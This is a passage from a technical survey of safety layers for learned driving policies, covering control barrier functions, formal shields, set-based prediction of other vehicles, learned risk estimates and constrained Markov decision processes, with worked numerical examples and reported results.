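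The spaceship is more like a car than the ball is, because its engines change its speed and it cannot stop at once. Since the layer predicts only one step ahead, Dalal and colleagues moved the limits inwards by 0.05 in a corridor of width 1, so that corrections began a few steps before the wall. A fixed margin works at low speeds but may be too small at higher ones, because a car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed. The walls were also stationary, and there was no bound on the error in the layer's learned predictions. The experiments recorded zero violations, but the proof does not guarantee this result because it covers only the calculation of the correction.

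### Barrier functions and a car-following example

A designer who knows the vehicle's equations of motion can derive the safety condition instead of learning it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the usual method. The designer chooses a barrier function $h$, which is negative in every unsafe state, and the layer permits only commands for which

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h),$$

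where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The simplest choice, $\alpha(h)=h$, gives $dh/dt \ge -h$. When $h$ is large it may fall quickly, but as it approaches zero it must fall ever more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A car that starts with $h(0)>0$ therefore keeps $h(t)\ge h(0)e^{-t}$, which never reaches zero.

An older condition required $dh/dt \ge 0$ everywhere. That also keeps the car safe, but it would never allow the car to reduce its safety margin, even when the only other vehicle is far ahead. The newer condition also makes $h$ rise again if noise or a modelling error has pushed the car into a state with $h<0$.

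For car following, Ames and colleagues use the gap minus a minimum time headway multiplied by the car's own speed. With a headway of 2 s,

$$h = D - 2v,$$

where $D$ is the gap and $v$ the car's speed. Take the car from the RSS example, which travels at 15 m/s, 32 m behind another at 10 m/s. Then $h = 32 - 30 = 2$ m. The gap shrinks by 5 m every second, and an acceleration $a$ changes the term $2v$ at the rate $2a$, so

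$$\frac{dh}{dt} = (10-15) - 2a = -5-2a.$$

The condition $dh/dt \ge -h$ becomes $-5-2a \ge -2$, or $a \le -1.5$ m/s². If the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², the safety layer replaces it with the nearest permitted command, which is to brake at 1.5 m/s². The layer would leave a command to brake at 2 m/s² unchanged.

If the policy keeps proposing acceleration and the front car holds its speed, the layer briefly brakes at slightly more than 1.5 m/s², then more and more gently. The car's speed approaches 10 m/s and its gap approaches 20 m, or two seconds. Under RSS, the same car would start braking about half a second later, but at 4 m/s² or more.

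This calculation works because $h$ contains the car's speed, which the acceleration changes immediately. If $h$ were only the gap minus 15 m, its derivative would be −5 whatever the acceleration, and the layer could not change it. For such cases, Ames and colleagues impose a condition on the second derivative of $h$, which contains the acceleration.

### Allowing for limited brakes and steering

With the condition $dh/dt \ge -h$, the layer can intervene too late if the brakes are weak. Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 30 m/s and its policy proposes to hold that speed. With a 2 s headway, $h = D - 60$ and $dh/dt = -30$, so the layer first intervenes at $h = 30$, when the queue is 90 m away. But a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs $30^2/8 = 112.5$ m to stop. About a third of a second after the layer intervenes, the condition requires harder braking than the car can produce, and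 the quadratic program has no solution. A collision is already unavoidable at that moment, even though $h$ is still about 21 m.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, solved this for cruise control by building the braking limit into the function. Their $h$ is the present gap minus the largest distance the car could need if both cars braked as hard as possible from now on:

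$$h = D - \max_{0\le t\le T}\big[\Delta(t) + \tau\,(v - bt)\big].$$

Here $\Delta(t)$ is how much the gap has shrunk after $t$ seconds, $\tau$ is the required headway, $b$ is the car's maximum deceleration and $T$ is the time it needs to stop. For the queue, with $\tau$ = 2 s and $b$ = 4 m/s², the required distance is 120.5 m. The car needs 112.5 m to stop, and the other 8 m preserve the headway while it slows.

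They compared the two functions in a simulation that limited acceleration and braking to 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²). The car began at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, and its target speed was 22 m/s. With the simple function, it kept its headway but exceeded the limit. With the rebuilt function, it braked earlier, kept its headway and stayed within the limit. The rebuilt function assumes that there is no reaction delay and that the front car's maximum braking is known, so it relies on the same kind of assumption as the RSS distance.

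Steering has the same problem, because a car that drifts sideways cannot stop drifting at once. Ames and colleagues allow the car to move up to 0.9 m from the lane centre and limit its sideways acceleration to 0.3 g. For a car drifting outwards at speed $w$, with offset $y$ on that side,

$$h = 0.9 - y - \frac{w^2}{2\times 0.3\,g}.$$

The last term is the distance the car needs to stop drifting sideways. A car 0.8 m off centre that drifts at 0.5 m/s needs about 4 cm and has 10 cm left. At 1 m/s it would need 17 cm, so $h$ is already negative while the car is still inside its lane. In a simulation on a curved road at 27.7 m/s, the car stayed within both limits.

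A conventional controller proposed the commands in these simulations, but the proofs do not depend on their source, so the same layers can correct commands from a neural network.

### Barrier layers around learned driving policies

*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) added a barrier layer to a reinforcement learning policy that had received too little training to keep within the road boundaries. The study covered the vehicle with three circles to calculate its distance from the boundary. In four simulated scenarios, with five runs of 30 seconds each, the policy caused on average 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions without the layer and none with it.

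Traffic is harder because the obstacles move. Xu and colleagues tested their layer on maps of a roundabout and an intersection in Aachen, Germany. One learned network controlled all the vehicles, 16 on the roundabout and 12 at the intersection, and proposed a speed and a steering angle for each every 0.1 s. The vehicles could brake at up to 6 m/s².

Their layer looks ahead until every vehicle has stopped. For a proposed command, it predicts what happens if the vehicle applies that command for one step, then brakes as hard as possible while steering along its route. The smallest clearance along this predicted stop, minus a required minimum, is the barrier value $B$. The layer chooses the nearest command for which

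$$B(\text{next state}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,B(\text{present state}),$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. If $B$ is non-negative now, braking along the route always satisfies this condition, because the vehicle then simply carries out the stop that the layer has already checked. At least one permitted command therefore exists at every step. Xu and colleagues call this property recursive feasibility.

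They compared the layer with five barrier filters, which constrain only the next step's motion, and with model predictive shielding, which makes the same prediction as the layer but replaces every rejected command with full braking. The following results come from ten policies, each tested in six one-minute simulated runs. Half of the runs used a map that the policy had not trained on.

| Layer | Collisions per km | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle steps | Computing time per step |
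|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | – | – |
| Five one-step barrier filters | 0.25 to 1.22 | – | 4.7 to 15.8 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 65.7 | 12.3 ms |
| Xu and colleagues' layer | 0 | 3.3 | 12.6 ms |

Every collision under the one-step filters followed a step in which the quadratic program had no solution. One of these filters used the same exact vehicle outlines as the new layer and still allowed 0.61 collisions per km, so the short look-ahead caused the failures rather than a crude model of the vehicles' shape. With the new layer, the number of vehicles reaching their exits rose from 0.87 to 1.20 per second because vehicles no longer crashed on the way, so the layer did not prevent collisions by stopping traffic. The computing time of 12.6 ms, which assumes a separate processor for each vehicle, is well within the 100 ms between decisions.

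Xu and colleagues deliberately took the baseline policies from an early stage of training, because these collided often and would test the layers hard. A better policy needs less correction. Without any layer, policies trained with a penalty based on the new barrier value had only 0.05 collisions per km on the map where they trained, but 0.59 on the other map. The layer is therefore most useful on roads that differ from the training roads.

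The corrections can also be used to train the policy. Xu and colleagues continued training with the layer switched on and penalised each proposed action in proportion to its correction. No collisions occurred during this extra training, and the policy's collision rate when driving without the layer fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per km. The policy had learned most of what the layer enforces, but it still collided once every 25 km without it.

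In another test, controlled vehicles replaced 1,264 recorded human-driven vehicles at the roundabout. They had no collisions over 115 km, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 s. Some of the gain came from entering the roundabout in front of vehicles that had the right of way. In one scenario, a circulating vehicle had to brake from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s to let another in. The layer permits this because it calculates clearances and contains no traffic rules. It could rely on the circulating vehicle to make room only because the same kind of layer controlled that vehicle.

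### What the guarantee depends on

The simulated vehicles in Xu and colleagues' tests followed exactly the equations that the layer used for its predictions. The theorem already rules out collisions at every 0.1 s step under those conditions, so the zero collisions in the table confirm that the software implements the theorem, but do not show what happens when a real car differs from the model. The theorem also requires every vehicle to run the layer and broadcast its state and route without delay. Pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers do neither, and Xu and colleagues leave them and tests on physical vehicles to future work.

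The car-following example shows how a wrong model weakens the guarantee. Suppose worn brakes deliver only two thirds of every commanded deceleration. The layer recalculates its command as the gap shrinks, which recovers part of the shortfall, but $h$ still falls below zero after about a second. The car is then less than two seconds behind the one ahead, though still far from hitting it. A larger error, or a front car that brakes at the same time, could close the remaining gap.

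The proofs also assume that the reported gap and speeds, which the layer uses to calculate $h$ and $dh/dt$, are correct. If the reported gap is longer than the true gap, the layer permits too much acceleration even if it makes no calculation error.

### When no safe correction exists

Even if a layer's model and state are correct, there may be no command within the car's limits that satisfies its condition. Some ways of handling this remove the protection when the car most needs it. *CALOS* (2026), a safety layer for quadrotors, responds by applying the policy's uncorrected action, clipped only to what the motors can do. With this fallback, if the policy in the queue example proposed holding speed, the car would hit the queue at nearly 30 m/s. Braking at the full 4 m/s² from the moment the program became infeasible would reduce the impact speed to about 15 m/s.

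Another method is to add slack, which lets the program violate a constraint by some amount in exchange for a large penalty. *A Differentiable Chassis Safety Layer for Intelligent Vehicle Motion Control* (2026) does this for a steering policy, with one slack variable for the vehicle's handling limits and another for tyre grip. Slack lets the solver return a command even when none satisfies the strict constraints, but that command may be unsafe. The one-step filters in Xu and colleagues' comparison needed slack in 18% to 59% of steps, and collisions still occurred.

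Two constraints can conflict even when each could be satisfied alone. In the car-following example, the car ahead requires an acceleration of at most −1.5 m/s². If a vehicle close behind also required the car to brake no harder than 1 m/s², no acceleration would satisfy both constraints. The closed-form layer of Dalal and colleagues would not detect this conflict. The proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² violates only the first constraint, so the formula would correct it to −1.5 m/s², which violates the second. Corners caused no trouble in their own tasks, but a car in dense traffic often has vehicles ahead, behind and alongside. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, which extends the layer to several agents, also proposes a way to handle infeasible corrections.

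Xu and colleagues avoid such conflicts by dividing responsibility for each gap between the two vehicles, giving the larger share to the one approaching the other. The checked stop satisfies every constraint at once, so a vehicle can fall back on it if the solver fails, provided the vehicle starts in a state from which the stop is safe. If another road user suddenly enters the stopping path, that condition no longer holds, and the layer has no proven command left.

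## Shields based on formal models and predicted vehicle positions

A correcting layer can let the car enter a state from which a crash is unavoidable, and then no safe command remains. Shields address this with a formal model of the car's surroundings. A program uses this model to compute the states from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, and the shield permits only actions that keep the car in those states.

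### A game solved in advance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gave a general method for computing a shield. The designer supplies a safety specification of what must never happen and an abstract model of how the surroundings can respond to each action. The specification is written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events.

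Their running example is the controller of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. One part of the specification reads

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{close}) \rightarrow \mathbf{XX}\,\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{close}\big),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". In words, a valve that closes must stay closed for two more one-second steps. According to the model, 1 to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litres per second flow out at all times. The model does not need to say how likely each rate is.

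A program combines the specification and the model into a game between the surroundings and the controller. In each round, the surroundings produce any observation that the model allows, and the controller picks an action. The controller loses if the specification is ever broken. Solving the game means finding the winning region $W$, the set of states from which the controller can avoid losing whatever the surroundings do. The program starts with all the states that satisfy the specification and deletes any state in which some observation leaves the controller no action leading to a remaining state. It repeats this until it finds nothing more to delete. In state $g$, after observation $l$, the shield permits the actions

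$$\{a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W\},$$

where $\delta$ gives the next state of the game.

For the tank, the game has 602 states, and solving it gives two limits that the designer did not write into the specification. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. If the valve opens at 94 litres, it must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres may flow in and none flow out, so the tank could overflow. The shield also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it at 3 litres could empty the tank in the same way.

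For a car, the calculation removes states in which a crash has not yet happened but is unavoidable. In the earlier example, a car approaching a stationary queue at 30 m/s needs 112.5 m to stop, so a state with a gap of 100 m lies outside $W$.

The shield guarantees safety because every action it permits leads to a state in $W$, and every state in $W$ has at least one permitted action. The shield therefore never runs out of actions, and the controller never breaks the specification. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, because it forbids an action only if the model allows a later course of events in which no controller could prevent a violation.

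Both results hold only while the surroundings behave as the model allows. Any other behavior counts as a win for the controller, since the shield only has to work in surroundings that match the model. In the tank game, all such behavior leads to a single state from which the controller wins whatever it does, so a shield that reaches this state permits every action from then on.

A shield can mask unsafe actions before the policy chooses, or replace an unsafe action afterwards. The policy can also rank several actions, and the shield then selects the highest-ranked safe one. A shield that acts afterwards works even with a policy that is already trained.

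A designer who uses such a shield during training must decide what reward to give a rejected action. A penalty trains the policy to avoid the action but does not guarantee that it will. If the rejected action earns the reward of its substitute instead, training does not discourage it. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after training in both cases.

In their very simple driving test, a car on a map of 480 by 480 pixels learned to circle a block without hitting the walls, with no other traffic. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. That distance is ample, since a car facing a wall needs only about 23 pixels to turn parallel to it. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

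Real traffic is much harder to model as a finite game. The lane-change policy described below receives 16 numbers, and dividing each into ten levels would give $10^{16}$ states. A coarser model has fewer states, but it must still allow for everything the traffic could do, so a shield built from it forbids many harmless actions.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes shields easier to build by generating the formal model automatically from a simulated environment. It computes the shield once, before training, and lets the user choose risk thresholds. Its demonstrations are small grid worlds, including one in which the agent must escape a pursuer and the shield assumes the worst the pursuer could do. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves highly dynamic continuous environments, which would include roads, to future work.

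### Predicting every position another vehicle could reach

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, used a safety layer that examines only the present traffic situation instead of solving a game for every situation in advance. The layer predicts the set of positions each nearby vehicle could reach over the next few seconds and masks any manoeuvre that could take the car into one of these sets.

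Suppose a vehicle travels at 25 m/s, and the model allows it to brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 4 m/s². After $t$ seconds, it has covered between

$$25t - 4t^2 \quad\text{and}\quad 25t + 2t^2$$

metres. This range is 6 m long after one second and 24 m long after two. The set also widens sideways if the vehicle may change lanes.

Now suppose that the policy's own car also travels at 25 m/s and the policy selects a lane change that would put it 7 m in front of this vehicle. The driver behind will most likely hold a steady speed, which would keep the gap at 7 m. But the driver could accelerate and gain 8 m in two seconds, so the predicted set overlaps the car's position and the layer masks the lane change. A layer that predicted only the most likely behaviour would allow it.

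The policy of Krasowski and colleagues receives the distances and relative speeds of six neighbouring vehicles, the car's own speed and acceleration, and its distance along and across the road from a goal area. It can change lane to the left or right, or stay in its lane. The layer first removes lane changes that would leave the road. For each remaining manoeuvre, a planner generates many possible trajectories lasting up to 2.7 s, with different final speeds and sideways positions, and discards those the car could not physically follow. The layer then compares the car's position with the predicted sets in every time interval.

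A trajectory that is clear for 2.7 s may still end too close to the car ahead. The layer therefore adds full braking to the end of the trajectory and tests whether the planned part ends in an invariably safe state, meaning one from which the car can remain safe indefinitely. These states play the same role as the winning region in the game. The car never performs the added braking.

If no manoeuvre passes, the layer switches to an adaptive cruise control that its designers have proved safe for an unlimited time. The braking test is meant to ensure that the cruise control takes over while there is still enough road to stop.

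Wang and Althoff turn the policy's action into an intended trajectory and pair it with a fail-safe trajectory that leads to an invariably safe set. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, extend this approach from lane changes to intersections. *Runtime Assurance of Learning-Based Lane Changing Control* instead describes a design that switches between a learned controller and a second one, formally proves that the switching logic avoids collisions, and tests the design in SUMO.

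Vehicles that the sensors cannot see also need a prediction. In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) make predictions for road users who might be hidden, for example behind a parked truck. The predicted sets contain every behaviour that formalised traffic rules define as "acceptable", but not every physically possible one.

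### Results on recorded highway traffic

Krasowski and colleagues trained and tested their policies on highD, a dataset of real traffic at six places on German highways. They used 5.1 hours of recordings, divided into scenarios of about 12.5 seconds. In each scenario, they replaced one recorded vehicle with the policy's car and set the goal area where that vehicle had ended up. They kept 20% of the data for testing.

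They trained multilayer perceptrons, which use only the current observation, and LSTMs, which also keep a memory of earlier ones. They trained each kind with and without the safety layer, then tested the trained policies with the layer on and off.

| Layer in training | Layer in testing | Collisions caused by the car (perceptron / LSTM) | Goal reached (perceptron / LSTM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0.8% / 1.3% | 97.1% / 95.0% |
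| On | On | 0% / 0% | 75.4% / 87.5% |
| Off | On | 0% / 0% | about 87% / about 87% |
| On | Off | 27% / 23% | 62% / 25% lower than for policies trained without the layer |

The unprotected policies crashed in about 1% of scenarios. Each scenario lasts only 12.5 seconds, so this is roughly one crash every 16 to 26 minutes of driving. The layer removed these crashes, but it also made the cars miss the goal more often, by 7.5 percentage points for the LSTM and 21.7 for the perceptron. Their average speeds were almost the same as those of the human drivers they replaced, so much slower driving does not explain the missed goals. A car also misses the goal if it is in the wrong lane when the recording ends.

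The zeros in the table cover only collisions that the car caused. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths and cannot react, so a recorded vehicle drives into the policy's car if that car brakes where the original driver did not. Krasowski and colleagues excluded such scenarios. This is reasonable, since a real driver would usually have braked, but the test therefore cannot show whether the layer's caution leads to more rear-end collisions.

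The recordings were also fairly easy. The human drivers changed lanes only about once per ten scenarios, possibly because there was little traffic. Krasowski and colleagues report that their car drives more cautiously than people in dense traffic, where the predicted sets leave little free space.

In the last row of the table, the policies trained with the layer crashed in about a quarter of scenarios once it was switched off, far more often than the policies trained without one. The mask had kept them out of dangerous situations, so they had never learned to handle them. A plain mask gives a policy no feedback when it blocks an action. Nageshrao and colleagues stored each rejected manoeuvre with a collision penalty, and Xu and colleagues penalised each correction, so their policies could learn from the layer.

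A policy trained without the layer, which was then added afterwards, performed as well as the better of the two policies trained with it. Training with the layer took about 16 times as long. The policies needed only a third as many steps, but an average step took 5.46 s instead of 0.112 s, or about 49 times as long, because the layer has to generate and check every candidate trajectory. Training with the layer still makes sense if the car learns on a real road, where crashes during training are unacceptable.

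### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues used masking, but the same safety check can also support replacement or projection. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares the three methods. Masking has to check every action in advance, whereas replacement has to check only the proposed action and have one safe substitute available.

The benchmark uses two balancing tasks, an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, and neither involves driving or other road users. All three methods prevented every safety violation, while ordinary reinforcement learning did not. Replacement gave the best overall performance, even though it is the simplest to build. Penalizing the policy each time the safety check intervened also improved training.

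The absence of violations follows from the theory, so it should carry over to any task that meets the same assumptions. The ranking by reward may not carry over, because the effect of a substitute action on reward depends on the task. A pendulum that can return to its balance point a moment later loses little reward, but a car that brakes instead of changing lanes may miss its exit.

The benchmark also counts interventions, because a count of zero violations does not show whether the policy or the layer was mainly responsible for preventing them. The policies that Krasowski and colleagues trained with a mask had no collisions while the layer was on, but relied on it heavily.

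### What a proof of safety assumes

The game and the predicted sets support the same kind of theorem. For driving, it takes this form:

*If the car starts in a safe state, its motion matches the model, its measured state is correct to within a known error, other road users stay within the modelled behaviour, and every check finishes on time, then no collision occurs for which the car is responsible.*

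*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls this property legal safety. Like RSS, it does not rule out collisions that other drivers cause.

**Vehicle model.** The car must be able to carry out what the safety layer plans. Krasowski and colleagues assume a maximum deceleration of 11.5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.32 s. With these values, their safe-distance formula requires 10.2 m between a car at 15 m/s and one ahead at 10 m/s, whereas the RSS example with gentler braking required 33.5 m. Cars can brake at 11.5 m/s² on a dry road with good tyres, but not on a wet or icy one. If every car has less grip, stopping distances grow and the formula's distance becomes too short.

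The model must include everything that other road users might do. As with the braking limits in RSS, wide limits on their behaviour restrict the car's own movement, while narrow limits can exclude something that a real driver does. Krasowski and colleagues suggest a conformance test, which checks whether recorded behaviour stays inside the predicted sets. The test can reveal limits that are too narrow, but it cannot prove that limits are wide enough, because a driver may do something that is not in the recordings. The predictions also use traffic rules, such as the ban on driving backwards on a highway. If another driver breaks such a rule and causes a crash, the theorem remains true because the policy's car was not responsible, so the theorem does not guarantee that passengers are safe from such crashes.

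**Measured state.** The layer can allow for errors of a known size by enlarging the predicted sets. If a vehicle's measured position may be wrong by 0.5 m and its speed by 0.5 m/s, the layer must extend the set by 0.5 m at the start of the prediction and by 1.5 m after two seconds. In the lane-change example, the vehicle behind could gain up to 9.5 m on the car instead of 8 m. The theorem does not cover errors larger than the allowance, whether they come from a faulty sensor or an adversary.

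Late measurements cause a similar problem. At 25 m/s, a vehicle moves 5 m in 0.2 s, so a layer that receives the vehicle's position 0.2 s late has to consider everywhere the vehicle could have gone since. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) develops shields for delayed observations and tests them in a grid world and in CARLA. It also reports on probabilistic shields for automated valet parking. The thesis describes its work as the first use of shielding to avoid collisions in realistic driving simulators. That claim depends on defining both "shielding" and "realistic" narrowly, since Krasowski and colleagues had already tested a similar layer on recorded traffic.

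A safety check that finishes late is based on a traffic situation that has already changed. The layer can start its prediction from where the car will be when the calculation ends, but this requires a reliable upper limit on the calculation time. If the layer also keeps the last verified fail-safe manoeuvre ready, the car can begin that manoeuvre whenever a new check is late. Krasowski and colleagues write that their implementation must become faster before it can protect learned policies in real vehicles. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions an earlier real-time test on a physical F1TENTH car, a one-tenth-scale racing car.

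## Learned risk estimates and safety constraints in training

A shield needs a formal model of what other drivers might do, and it is hard to write one that is neither too narrow nor too wide. Several research groups instead use machine learning to estimate from driving data which situations are dangerous. These risk estimates can be used in a safety layer or to change the training objective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Car Path Planning and Control* (2024), a survey, distinguishes these two approaches to safety.

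### A learned boundary between safe and unsafe manoeuvres

In *Attention-Based Highway Safety Planner for Autonomous Driving via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Li (2024) put a learned safety layer after a highway planner. The planner is a deep Q-network that, like the network of Nageshrao and colleagues, rates a short list of manoeuvres. Its input is an occupancy grid, which divides the road around the car into cells, and an attention mechanism gives some cells more weight than others. The safety layer, a two-dimensional linear biased support vector machine, then filters out unsafe manoeuvres. They chose this method because it needs little computation and an engineer can interpret its decisions.

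A linear support vector machine learns a straight boundary between two classes of labelled examples. Let $x_i$ be two numbers that describe a manoeuvre, and let the label $y_i$ be 1 if the manoeuvre was safe and −1 if it was unsafe. In the usual biased version, training solves

$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C_u\!\!\sum_{i\ \text{unsafe}}\!\!\xi_i + C_s\!\!\sum_{i\ \text{safe}}\!\!\xi_i \quad\text{such that}\quad y_i(w^{\top}x_i+b)\ge 1-\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge 0.$$

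The first term keeps the boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. Each $\xi_i$ is zero if example $i$ lies well inside its own region, and grows as the example moves towards or past the boundary. The constants $C_u$ and $C_s$ set the penalties for mistakes on unsafe and safe examples, respectively. An ordinary support vector machine makes them equal. For driving, it makes sense to set $C_u$ higher, because letting a dangerous manoeuvre through is worse than blocking a harmless one.

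Suppose, for example, that one boundary would pass 10 of the recorded unsafe manoeuvres and block 10 of the safe ones, while a more cautious boundary would pass 2 and block 40. With a penalty of 1 for every mistake, the totals are 20 and 42, so the first boundary is better. Raising the penalty for each unsafe manoeuvre passed to 10 changes the totals to 110 and 60, which makes the cautious boundary better.

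With only two inputs, the learned rule is easy to read. If they were the gap $d$ to another vehicle and the closing speed $v$, the layer would accept a manoeuvre when $w_1 d + w_2 v + b > 0$. Since a longer gap is safer and a higher closing speed more dangerous, $w_1$ would be positive and $w_2$ negative. Dividing by $w_1$ gives

$$d - Tv > d_{\min}, \qquad T = -\frac{w_2}{w_1},\quad d_{\min} = -\frac{b}{w_1}.$$

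This is the gap test of Nageshrao and colleagues, except that training, rather than an engineer, sets the two constants. It would have the same weakness, because it ignores the two cars' speeds.

When such a layer rejects a manoeuvre, the planner still has ratings for the others, so the car can perform the best-rated one that passes. The layer can overrule the policy while the car drives, whereas the learned estimates described next affect the policy only during training.

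### Predicting danger to change the reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues, 2019) adds a learned module to the handwritten gap test. Three of the Ford researchers behind that test worked on both. The policy again drives on a simulated three-lane highway, taking 20 numbers as input and choosing among eight manoeuvres. The "handcrafted safety module" is the gap test with its substitute braking actions. The "dynamically-learned safety module" predicts whether the car will soon fail the gap test.

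Baheri and colleagues built the predictor before they trained the final policy. They first trained a driving policy without the learned module and recorded the states and actions as it drove. They then used this record to train a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. The network predicts the states over the next $k$ steps from recent states and actions.

While the final policy is being trained, the handcrafted module still replaces manoeuvres that fail the gap test. After each permitted manoeuvre, the predictor forecasts the next $k$ states, and the algorithm applies the gap test to each. If any state fails, the algorithm gives the manoeuvre a large penalty and stores it in the collision buffer, which supplies half of the training examples.

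Suppose the car ahead is 40 m away and the closing speed is 4 m/s. With the constants of Nageshrao and colleagues, the manoeuvre passes, since 40 − 3 × 4 = 28 m, which is above the 15 m threshold. But the predictor forecasts that the car ahead will slow down, leaving a gap of 28 m and a closing speed of 8 m/s after two seconds. The manoeuvre then fails, since 28 − 3 × 8 = 4 m. The car still performs the manoeuvre, but the policy learns to rate it as dangerous.

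Using a crash forecast to penalise the earlier manoeuvre at once should speed up learning. An ordinary value network learns about a distant crash gradually, because each update carries the penalty back by only one step. If the forecast is wrong, though, the policy learns to avoid a harmless manoeuvre.

Baheri and colleagues trained three policies for 3,500 episodes each, one with both modules, one with only the handcrafted module and one with neither. The policy with both earned more reward during training than the one with only the handcrafted module. They then froze these two policies and tested them in 3,000 evaluations with different amounts of traffic. The policy with both modules had fewer collisions but still had some, and Baheri and colleagues write that even one is unacceptable in a self-driving car. Collisions became more frequent as traffic increased.

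The learned module must have produced this improvement through training, because the algorithm uses its forecasts only to change the reward and the stored examples. The forecasts cannot affect the actions of a frozen policy. With only one trained policy of each kind, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the module rather than from ordinary variation between training runs.

Dong and Guo (2025), in *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections*, also use a learned prediction in the reward. They train a network to estimate the long-term collision risk of a vehicle entering an intersection without traffic lights, and convert the estimate into a dense reward, which gives the policy feedback at many steps instead of only after a crash. They report that both safety and traffic efficiency improved in simulation. Fan, Lei and Chang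 (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, describe a related method in which human experts take over in hazardous situations during training and demonstrate safer driving.

### The fear model

A predictor like Baheri's gives one expected future, so it may miss a less likely but more dangerous one. *Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a learned danger signal that also accounts for uncertainty. The signal, called fear, is modelled on the amygdala, a brain region that triggers defensive reactions to threats.

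The researchers' university, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore (NTU, 2024), explains that the signal combines expected harm with uncertainty about what will happen. To estimate both, the system needs a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how traffic will respond to the car's actions. *FNI-RL* by TMIS-Turbo, the project's code repository, describes the method as "adversarial imagination" inside constrained reinforcement learning. Here, "adversarial" refers to unfavourable futures that the system imagines during training, not to someone falsifying the car's observations.

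Researchers commonly measure a world model's uncertainty by training several models and comparing their predictions. Suppose three models predict the gap to an oncoming car two seconds after a left turn begins. If they predict 18, 19 and 20 m, the turn looks safe and the predictions are consistent. If they predict 2, 11 and 21 m, the average is about 11 m, but one model predicts a near miss and the wide spread shows that the average is unreliable. A fear signal that includes uncertainty would be higher for this turn than for one where all three models predict 11 m.

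In constrained reinforcement learning, the policy then maximises its reward subject to a limit on the danger signal. The later *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) states this limit explicitly. Its policy maximises long-term task performance while keeping the average of the fear signal $F_t$ across steps $t$ within a tolerable range. The limit deliberately does not apply at every step, so fear makes dangerous or uncertain actions less attractive during training, but the policy may still choose them if its average fear stays low enough. *Brain-SAD* (2026) also applies a fear-based constraint to a pair of policies.

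The original fear model did well in simulations with accurate observations. He, Wu and colleagues report that, across several safety-critical scenarios, it committed fewer safety violations than the other learning methods they tried and performed comparably to 30 certified human drivers. The repository lists five SUMO tasks, including unprotected turns, crossing an intersection and a longer drive to a destination. According to NTU, the model also avoided more collisions than the human drivers when another vehicle suddenly cut in. The comparison does not show that the model is safer than people in general, because it covers situations staged in a simulator, where human drivers lack some of the cues they would have in a real car.

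### Constrained Markov decision processes

The same kind of limit can apply directly to collisions. The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function $C$ and a limit $d$ to the ordinary process:

$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, R, C, p, \gamma, d).$$

At every step the policy now receives a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$. The training problem is

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{such that}\quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t c_t\right]\le d.$$

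If the cost is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise, and a collision ends the drive, then $J_C$ is slightly lower than the probability of a collision because of the discount factor. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, a collision at step 15 counts as 0.86, so a limit of 0.01 would allow about 1.16% of drives to end in a collision at that step.

The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem without a constraint. It introduces a number $\lambda \ge 0$, the multiplier, and defines

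$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

Take any policy and choose the $\lambda$ that makes $L$ as small as possible. If the policy's cost is below the limit, the bracket is negative, so the smallest value occurs at $\lambda = 0$ and $L$ equals the ordinary return. If the cost is above the limit, a larger $\lambda$ always makes $L$ smaller, so there is no lower bound. A policy that maximises this worst value must therefore respect the limit, and among the policies that do so it has the highest return:

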